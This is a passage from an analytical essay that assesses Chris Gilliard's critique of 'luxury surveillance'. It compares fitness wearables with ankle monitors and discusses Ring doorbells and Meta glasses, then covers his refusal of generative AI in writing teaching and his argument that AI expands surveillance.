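| Who pays | Often the wearer, through fees, although an agency chose the device | The wearer, who chose the device |
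| Who receives the data | The supplier and the supervising officers | The wearer, plus any apps and services the wearer connects |
| Who can take it off | Only the authorities | The wearer, at any time |
| What happens on refusal | Possibly jail or detention | Nothing, unless an employer or insurer has attached a reward or penalty |

Gilliard's running joke is that the watch collects far more data than the monitor, and he is largely right. But the gap is narrowing as monitors collect more. Logic magazine described a model with an accelerometer, which could show a parole officer when the wearer was asleep. The Nation's *Why Everyone Should Care About Mass E-carceration* reported that some monitors let the authorities listen to children's conversations, even with their lawyers. Gilliard and Golumbia cite the ShadoWatch, a tamperproof wristwatch for people on parole or probation that also measures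 heart rate and blood pressure.

Gilliard and Golumbia are less convincing about where the data go. They write that device sales matter less than a secondary market in predicting and controlling behaviour, which is "where the real money is". But Apple makes its money from the watch, and under its standard security settings it encrypts synced health data so that it cannot read them. Google fits the description better, but in 2020 it had to promise European regulators that it would keep Fitbit users' health data out of its advertising business for ten years.

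The last two rows of the table damage the comparison most. Police in Atlanta killed Rayshard Brooks in June 2020. Four months earlier, he had described in an interview what it was like to live on probation with an ankle monitor. According to the law review article *Punitive Surveillance*, he said it made leading his life "impossible" and made him feel like an animal. Apple Watch owners don't have that complaint, and when Gilliard and Golumbia write that people with fitness trackers are "effectively putting themselves on parole", they leave out the most important part of parole, that somebody can send you back to prison.

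Gilliard later called the difference "in many ways, a matter of context". That concedes most of the objection, because the context was what harmed Brooks. The comparison is useful for a narrower point, which is that the same sensors can move from voluntary to compulsory use without a redesign.

Workplace wellness programmes show how this happens. US rules bar employers from collecting certain health data unless employees volunteer it, so employers offer a bonus to those who do. Those who decline earn less than colleagues who agree, which makes the bonus hard to distinguish from a fine. Gilliard has since added examples of devices that few workers will be able to refuse, including Amazon's smart glasses for its own staff and the body cameras that the police supplier Axon sells for shop and hospital staff.

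Devices can also become harsher without changing much. The psychologist Robert Gable developed early electronic monitoring with his brother to help offenders reform. In the Florida Action Committee's *Reconsidering the Ankle Monitor*, he calls the modern version "a more efficient way to do the same bad thing".

### What buyers get and what they know

Gilliard thinks the benefits of wearables are "highly overrated". He told the Virginia students that the research he had read found no strong correlation between wearables and better health, and that the devices make people more anxious about what they are doing. He advised Navaroli's listeners to go for a walk and go to bed on time.

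He is about half right. In a 2022 paper in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Ferguson and colleagues reviewed 39 systematic reviews of activity trackers, covering about 164,000 people. Trackers led people to walk roughly 1,800 more steps a day and lose about a kilogram. The effects on blood pressure, cholesterol, blood sugar and quality of life were usually small and often not statistically significant. So the devices get people moving, which is what most buyers want from them, but the evidence that they improve health in other ways is much thinner. The extra steps are still a real benefit, and buyers who value them have not been fooled.

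Gilliard also says that buyers do not understand their devices as surveillance. His evidence comes mostly from conversations. When he explains how doorbell cameras harm other people, they reply that they still need to get their packages, which suggests indifference more than ignorance. He also told Navaroli that comparing watches to ankle monitors used to scandalise people, but "nobody fights me on it anymore". If so, many people now see the resemblance and buy the watch anyway, and explaining it again will not change much.

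### How the harm is supposed to spread

Gilliard and Golumbia's most ambitious claim is that the carrot of luxury surveillance for some people "authorizes the stick" for others. When well-off people proudly wear trackers, tracking starts to seem normal, and it becomes harder to object to it on behalf of a parolee or a warehouse worker.

This is a claim about cause and effect, and neither man tested it. A proper test would follow people before and after they bought a device and ask whether they became more willing to accept police cameras or monitoring at work. Rogers's *Styling the Surveillance Self* examines how the fashion press presents wearables favourably. That shows somebody is trying to make them desirable, but not that the effort changes anyone's view of surveillance. American courts also began using ankle monitors in the 1980s, decades before the Fitbit, so imposed surveillance did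 not need a luxury version to get started, though the luxury version may have helped it grow.

How harm spreads in practice is easier to document. Data that a customer collects for one purpose can reach someone who wants it for another. By July 2022, Amazon had given police footage from Ring doorbells 11 times that year without the owners' consent, according to a letter that Senator Edward Markey released. This was rare given the millions of doorbells in use, but owners could not prevent it. Police can get far more with a warrant. The results are sometimes good, as when Fitbit data helped convict a Connecticut man, Richard Dabate, of murdering his wife.

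Just Tech's *You Are a Warrant Away from Incrimination* gives a more troubling, hypothetical example. Two privileged university students decide on an abortion in a state that has made it a crime, and their searches and their car leave a trail of evidence. This is the best support for Gilliard's warning that the harms "eventually come for everyone", because a change in the law made seemingly harmless data dangerous without any change to the students' devices.

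As a general prediction, though, the warning is hard to assess, because "eventually" has no date. It is also hard to reconcile with his view that surveillance ends up serving whoever already has power. If that is right, some people will stay on what he calls the right end of the camera. He says he stresses the danger to comfortable people because he has found that it isn't enough to say a product hurts trans people or women, though he would prefer to live in a society where it was.

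### Video doorbells

Doorbell cameras suit his argument better than watches do, because they record people who never agreed to it. He told the UVA Law audience about a friend in Beverly Hills who bought a Ring against his advice. The friend was soon sending him clips of passers-by and asking whether to call the police about someone who had lingered. Gilliard described a loop in which the camera makes ordinary movement in the street look suspicious, and the owner grows anxious and checks it more often. The checking feels like protection, so the owner buys more devices.

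Gilliard also tells a story about someone, probably a child, egging cars on his street. When his car was hit, a neighbour offered him Ring footage to give to the police. Gilliard lives in an area with a large Arab and Muslim population and thought the culprit might well be a brown child. He declined the footage and cleaned the car with white vinegar. He pointed out that without the camera, hardly anyone would have thought of involving the police.

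He also has an economic explanation for the doorbell camera. Amazon used to bear the loss when thieves took a parcel from a doorstep. In his account, the doorbell began as a way to cut those losses, and customers now pay for the equipment themselves. He would rather they used a parcel locker or asked a neighbour. He does not much mind if someone keeps a camera's recordings on a server in the basement, but he objects to the connection to Amazon and the police.

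Gilliard had set out a longer history in a November 2021 *Wired* article, "A Black Woman Invented Home Security. Why Did It Go So Wrong?" The woman was Marie Van Brittan Brown, a nurse in Queens, New York, who applied for a patent with her husband in 1966. Her system had a camera behind a set of peepholes, an indoor monitor, a microphone for talking to visitors and a button to summon help. It had most of the features of a modern video doorbell, but the pictures went to a screen in her home, and no company kept them or used them to build a network.

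Gilliard says there is no empirical evidence that the cameras keep people safe, and cites the journalists Cyrus Farivar and Alfred Ng. Farivar, reporting for NBC News in 2020, contacted 40 police forces that worked with Ring, and 13 told him they had made no arrests from its footage. That is a poor record for a product sold on security, though arrest figures don't include burglars who saw a camera and left.

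Research on public CCTV gives Gilliard less support. A 2019 review by Piza and colleagues, covering 40 years of evaluations, found that crime fell by about 13 per cent in places with cameras compared with places without them. The effect was clearest for car crime and other property offences, and there was none for violence. Doorbells differ from monitored cameras in a car park, so the figure does not transfer directly, but it makes "no evidence" a risky summary. Gilliard and Golumbia go further in their essay, writing that Ring owners feel less safe than before. A simple comparison of owners with their neighbours could not establish that, because anxious people are more likely to buy a camera.

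### Amazon's bedroom and Meta's glasses

On 20 October 2022, *The Atlantic* published Gilliard's *Amazon and the Rise of ‘Luxury Surveillance’*, which brought the idea to its largest audience. It opens with an imagined morning in a house full of real Amazon products. A bedside device has monitored the owner's sleep, a wristband detects "low energy" in her voice, and a robot films the dog. Amazon's hardware chief had just described the company's goal as "ambient intelligence", technology that recedes into the background but is always there.

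Gilliard compares this with Detroit, where police use cameras and microphones that detect gunshots. His most original suggestion is that Amazon, which already measures its warehouse staff minute by minute, may come to manage its customers the same way, with the customers paying for it. The essay quotes Amazon's reply that nobody views identifiable Halo health data without the user's permission and that its Halo bands had no GPS. Gilliard answered that location is only one of the things a device can track.

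Less than a year later, Amazon shut down the whole Halo line, including the bedside device in Gilliard's opening scene, because too few customers wanted it. He had noticed something similar with voice assistants, which Amazon had practically given away and people mostly used to turn on the lights.

By 2025 the product that bothered him most was Meta's Ray-Ban camera glasses. He told Navaroli that they exist mainly to make constant surveillance normal and harassment easier. To people who described harmless uses, he replied that one can use an AK as a doorstop, but "that's not what it's for". The comparison is unfair at least to blind people, who wear the glasses to have their surroundings described to them. His claim about Meta's motive is also a guess, since Meta depends on Apple's and Google's phones and has an obvious commercial reason to want its own device. But the glasses pose a risk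 to bystanders whatever the motive, because somebody across a café cannot easily tell whether the glasses are recording.

Meta's glasses have done much better than Google's did. Their manufacturer, EssilorLuxottica, reported in early 2025 that it had sold two million pairs since October 2023. These sales lend some support to Gilliard's view that people get used to such things. When Navaroli recalled that the public had shamed people out of wearing Google Glass, Gilliard answered, "We can again, right?"

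Ring provided evidence for his optimism in February 2026, when it bought a Super Bowl advertisement for Search Party, a feature that uses AI to look for a lost dog through outdoor cameras across a neighbourhood. According to The Avery Review, viewers called the advertisement "creepy" and "dystopian", and some publicly switched off their doorbells and cancelled their subscriptions. Ring's customers had owned networked cameras for years by then, so many people were evidently willing to have a camera on their own door but disliked seeing what all the cameras could do together.

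### The book

Gilliard has been expanding the idea into a book for MIT Press, also called *Luxury Surveillance*, which his fellowship first gave him time to work on. Part of its argument, he told Navaroli, is that technology companies used to offer a free service in exchange for a little surveillance. He thinks that deal was always dishonest, because few users knew how much data the companies took or that data brokers sorted people into categories such as parents whose child had just died of cancer. Now, he says, companies sell the surveillance itself as the benefit, claiming that a device that watches its owner sleep and listens to her talk to her partner will help her "optimize" her life.

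A biography at Just Security announced the book for 2025, but by January of that year The Nation's *The Problem With Cyberlibertarianism* (2025) gave the date as 2026. Georgetown Law still listed it as forthcoming in July 2026, and there is no sign that it has appeared since.

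## Refusing generative AI as a writing teacher and critic of surveillance

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Gilliard had been teaching writing, on and off, for nearly thirty years and criticising surveillance for about ten. Generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request, was relevant to both kinds of work. He has never tried ChatGPT. He told Navaroli in November 2025 that he didn't know what it looked like on a screen and would never use it.

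### What he wants abolished

Gilliard accepts the label "abolitionist". By this he means that many surveillance technologies should not exist, and that people should reject them in every way they can. He knows that some find this impractical.

Gilliard told the UVA Law audience that policy discussions usually drift towards how to make a product less harmful. Reformers who ask this assume that the product will stay, but Gilliard said that some products are "best smashed into bits". He quoted, from memory, an Amazon engineer who had written in an open letter that the Ring doorbell was incompatible with a free society, an objection that better privacy settings would not answer.

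Regulation affects more people than personal abstention does, and it can lead to abolition. In 2019 Gilliard asked Congress to make companies prove their products harmless before selling them. Such regulation would keep any product that failed the test from reaching the public, while personal abstention leaves the product in place for everyone else. Gilliard himself abstains only in part. He reads Apple News, relies on Google Alerts and orders from Amazon perhaps twice a year, and he says he is lucky to be able to avoid Amazon that much. A warehouse worker whose employer issues smart glasses has no such choice, and only a ban or a strong union would help her.

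Gilliard doesn't want to abolish every sensor. He told Navaroli it would be nice to have a fitness device that kept its data away from companies and authoritarian governments. He also said that he likes technology, though "Luddite" is probably the better label for him. He mostly objects to the link between a device and a powerful institution, and when he thinks a product exists because of that link, he wants it gone entirely.

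### Poison, asbestos and plastic

Gilliard asked the Virginia students to imagine that he had opened a restaurant, served a new substance and started poisoning people. Nobody would call it an improvement if his next version poisoned 20 per cent fewer, yet people constantly judge technology that way. He has a point about companies that take credit for reducing a harm they introduced. But the analogy assumes that the product is as useless as poison, and people disagree about whether ChatGPT is. Cars kill people too, but most of us count it as progress when a new model kills fewer, because we find cars useful.

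Gilliard's other analogy compares facial recognition to asbestos. He told *The Washington Post* in 2021 that people say we can't outlaw maths when they look at facial recognition, though nobody looks at asbestos and says we can't outlaw chemistry. The analogy works because banning one product doesn't ban the science behind it. He also had local reasons to choose facial recognition, since two of the best-known cases of police arresting someone after a false match happened in the Detroit area. One of the men learned of the false match only because an officer accidentally revealed that the computer must have been wrong.

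Detroit police later agreed, in a 2024 legal settlement, not to arrest people based solely on a facial recognition match. That rule would probably have spared at least one of the two men. But it doesn't address Gilliard's other objection, that people should be able to protest, worship or see a doctor without anyone identifying them, which becomes harder as facial recognition becomes more accurate.

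Asbestos regulation in the United States also shows how hard it is to decide that a technology has no legitimate use. The Environmental Protection Agency banned most asbestos products in 1989. Two years later a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban, partly because the agency had not shown that milder restrictions would fail. The agency banned chrysotile, the last type in use, only in 2024, and gave some chlorine makers up to 12 years to stop using it. Officials had to weigh benefits and make exceptions even for a substance that causes cancer. Gilliard has not described a comparable procedure. He is clear that the companies should not decide, and he and Golumbia wanted the public to have a say before anyone builds a product. But he often talks as if it were obvious that a technology has no legitimate use, when people with different needs would disagree.

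Generative AI makes this harder, because one model can write a threatening letter, translate a lease or find a bug in a program. Banning it would be closer to outlawing a branch of chemistry than to outlawing asbestos. Gilliard has also borrowed a comparison from the linguist Emily Bender, who suggested treating generative AI like plastic and avoiding it where possible. That comparison fits better, but it supports something weaker than a ban, since hospitals have good reasons to keep using plastic.

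Early critics of generative AI could say that its benefits were mostly promises. In HOLO's *It's Not Time to Chat with AI, But to Resist it* (2023), published when ChatGPT was two months old, the scholar Dan McQuillan argued that critics should stop giving "balance" to speculative benefits when the harms were proven. The newsletter Interrupted Thoughts, whose author professes to hate big tech, has since conceded that ChatGPT and Claude are "usually pretty great at finding sources". Gilliard could answer that a scholar's convenience does not excuse harm to others. That is a good answer, but it requires him to weigh the harm against the benefit, and he can no longer argue that generative AI has no legitimate use.

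### Writing as a way of thinking

Gilliard's first argument against ChatGPT comes from the classroom. He told the law students that writing, alone or with other people, shapes our thinking and helps us to "realize what we think about something". A student who drafts an essay puts down a claim, notices that the next paragraph doesn't support it, and has to change one of them. If ChatGPT supplies the draft, she starts with a finished claim and adjusts the wording. Gilliard therefore objected even to the suggestion that the software could produce a first draft for people to improve. A linguist made a similar case in Fortune (2023) that January, and considered the loss of writing as a way of thinking as pressing a concern as cheating.

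He had just published an essay on the subject in Slate, *ChatGPT will lead colleges to increase student surveillance. Here's how*, with his friend Pete Rorabaugh. Gilliard and Rorabaugh (2023) imagine a classroom where one AI sets the assignment, a second secretly does it for the student and a third checks whether a human did the work. All the tasks get done, but nobody learns anything. When a reader asked ChatGPT to grade the essay, it gave about a B-minus and advised rewriting the piece as a five-paragraph theme, the school formula of an introduction, three points and a conclusion. As a writing teacher, Gilliard found this "kind of offensive".

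He also gave Navaroli a historical reason. Slave states made it a crime to teach Black people to read, and libraries turned Black readers away within living memory. He finds it strange that, after such a long and bloody struggle for literacy, billionaires now offer a machine that will make reading unnecessary, and he is a little surprised that so many academics have gone along with it.

Research since then supports the core of his warning. Education Week (November 2026), in "Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple", reported on a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, of which only 52 could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. In one of the better experiments, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students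 different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with ordinary access to GPT-4 did 48 per cent better in practice sessions than students without it, then 17 per cent worse in an exam without help. Students whose version gave hints and withheld answers largely avoided this drop, but they did not score higher in the exam than students without GPT-4.

Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) studied essay writing, which is closer to Gilliard's subject than mathematics exercises are. They had 54 people write short essays using ChatGPT, a search engine or neither. Most of the ChatGPT group could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just handed in, while nearly everyone else could. The study was small, and remembering a sentence is a rough measure of having thought about it.

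So the evidence is against letting AI write the essay, but it does not settle whether a teacher should refuse the software altogether. Writing teachers disagree about that. Cepek calls for "complete resistance" in first-year writing courses, while denying being a Luddite. Dighton points out that the field has largely embraced new technologies, and connects generative AI with an older call for writing teachers and students to help redesign the tools they use.

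At Virginia, Gilliard called ChatGPT "a super complex autocomplete", a description that is now out of date. It has some basis in how language models learn, which is largely by predicting the next piece of text, but it doesn't indicate what they can now do. In December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?" (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that one of the company's internal models found the argument.

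The case for writing doesn't depend on the insult, however. A student who has AI write her essay loses the practice whether the result is good or bad, and better results make using AI more tempting.

### "Resistance is futile"

Gilliard and Rorabaugh wrote that their automated classroom was not inevitable, though it might feel that way to anyone who believed the hype. They explained this feeling using the "Borg Complex", an idea from L. M. Sacasas, who writes about technology and culture. *Borg Complex* (2013), published on The Frailest Thing, applied the term to people who assert or assume that resisting technology is futile. The name comes from the Borg, aliens in *Star Trek* who tell their victims that resistance is futile. Symptoms include using "Luddite" as a casual slur, acknowledging a concern only to dismiss it, and predicting a bleak future for anyone who won't adapt. Some people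 with a Borg Complex are delighted by the future they predict, and others are miserable about it.

Gilliard sees "a kernel of truth" in the attitude, since ChatGPT was out and teachers had to respond to it. But he rejects the idea that they must therefore accept whatever a company releases. He was especially irritated by people who, in his view, should have known better and were promoting ChatGPT for free. He said OpenAI did not need their help and its chief executive, Sam Altman, "isn't paying me". He said he would pull his hair out if he read another essay that revealed, 500 words in, that ChatGPT had written the opening.

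Golumbia had already challenged the assumption directly in an essay called "ChatGPT Should Not Exist", published shortly after the launch. Gilliard recalls that it met a lot of hostility. He told Navaroli that his friend had made "the right call" and that critics should say such things openly more often.

Sacasas added that diagnosing a Borg Complex does not prove a prediction wrong. One of his examples did fail. In 2013, the technology executive Phil Libin was certain that within three years he would never look at the world without augmented-reality glasses. Other predictions come true, sometimes because enough people believe them and act accordingly. Gilliard used similar language himself when he ended the Navaroli interview by saying that more pushback against technology companies was "inevitable".

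Schools have since given Gilliard some evidence that institutions can refuse generative AI. In early 2023 New York City and Seattle blocked ChatGPT on school networks and devices, although *Alarmed by A.I. Chatbots* noted that students could easily get around the block. New York dropped its ban within months. Then, in September 2026, the city announced a new ban on student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to "AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?" (Education Week, September 2026). These are the two largest school districts in the country, but they are restricting what children do at school, which falls well short of deciding that the product should not exist.

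These bans also put Gilliard in an awkward position. He became known for attacking a filter that hurt students who had no internet at home, and a block on ChatGPT has the same weakness, since pupils with a laptop and a good connection can still use it at home. Enforcement is a bigger problem, because it can lead to more surveillance. The title of the Slate essay predicted that colleges would respond to ChatGPT by watching students more closely, and software marketed as detecting AI writing shows why that worried him. Liang and colleagues (2023) tested seven early detectors on 91 essays by non-native speakers of English, and on average the detectors wrongly flagged 61 per cent of them as machine-made. A teacher who bans AI but won't spy on students has to persuade them not to use it or have them write in class.

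Gilliard has said a good deal about hype but very little about existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The subject does not come up in the Virginia talk or the Navaroli interview. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) treats warnings about the end of civilisation as part of the hype that followed the launch. On KQED, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna described AI's boosters and its doomers as two sides of the same coin. Gilliard, who cites Bender on plastic, has not said whether he shares that view. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked Golumbia's question in *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023 because people kept telling him that OpenAI was risking the future of humanity. Gilliard gave more immediate reasons when he told the law students that ChatGPT would make hate speech and misinformation much easier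 to produce and would bury the internet in "trash".

### Recordings that nobody had time to watch

Third, he argues that generative AI is a form of surveillance, though people rarely discuss it as one. It is his main example of how companies now sell surveillance as a benefit, when it used to be something users accepted in exchange for a product, because an assistant meant to improve someone's life must first observe it.

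AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf, take this furthest. To book a dinner with friends, an agent needs access to the person's calendar, contacts, messages and payment card. Gilliard credited the point to Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal. He was not sure that agents would ever fully work, but said that if they did, the surveillance would be "unprecedented".

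His doubt was reasonable in November 2025. Mazeika and colleagues had just tested agents on real freelance projects in "Remote Labor Index" (October 2025), and the best agent matched a human professional on 2.5 per cent of them. In "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2. Agents still fall short on most of these projects, but they work well enough that many people will have a reason to give them access. Gilliard was too sceptical of the technology, which makes his warning about it more urgent.

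Police body cameras have produced many hours of footage that nobody has watched, because no department would pay people to do it. AI companies promise software that can review it. Gilliard often cites the scholars Woodrow Hartzog and Evan Selinger on obscurity, the protection people get when information about them is hard to find or piece together. Much of that protection existed because it was expensive to pay people to review the information, and cheaper software removes it even if nobody installs another camera.

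Others now describe this happening. EFF, a digital rights group, warns that AI greatly reduces the time and labour needed to process personal data, and has raised concerns about police using generative AI to turn body-camera recordings into reports. Kugler, in *Could AI Supercharge the Government Surveillance Stack?*, explains that staff used to have to connect number-plate readers, face databases and social media monitoring by hand, but a model that handles both text and images can search them together. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* also discusses the communications of Americans that US agencies sweep up without a warrant while targeting foreigners. Language models make it practical to query these existing archives.

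This is the best of his three arguments, but it supports a narrower remedy than abolition. Someone who runs a model on her own computer doesn't have to send her data to anyone. Similarly, Gilliard tolerates a camera that records to a server in the basement, which doesn't have to involve Amazon. EFF has different positions for different users, at least on face recognition, where it wants a ban for governments and meaningful restrictions for companies.

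Researchers can also use software to scrutinise the police. Voigt and colleagues (2017) used it to analyse transcripts of body-camera footage from nearly a thousand traffic stops in Oakland, California, and found that officers spoke less respectfully to Black drivers than to white ones. Gilliard's usual question about who controls the recordings applies here too, since the researchers depended on the Oakland police for the footage.
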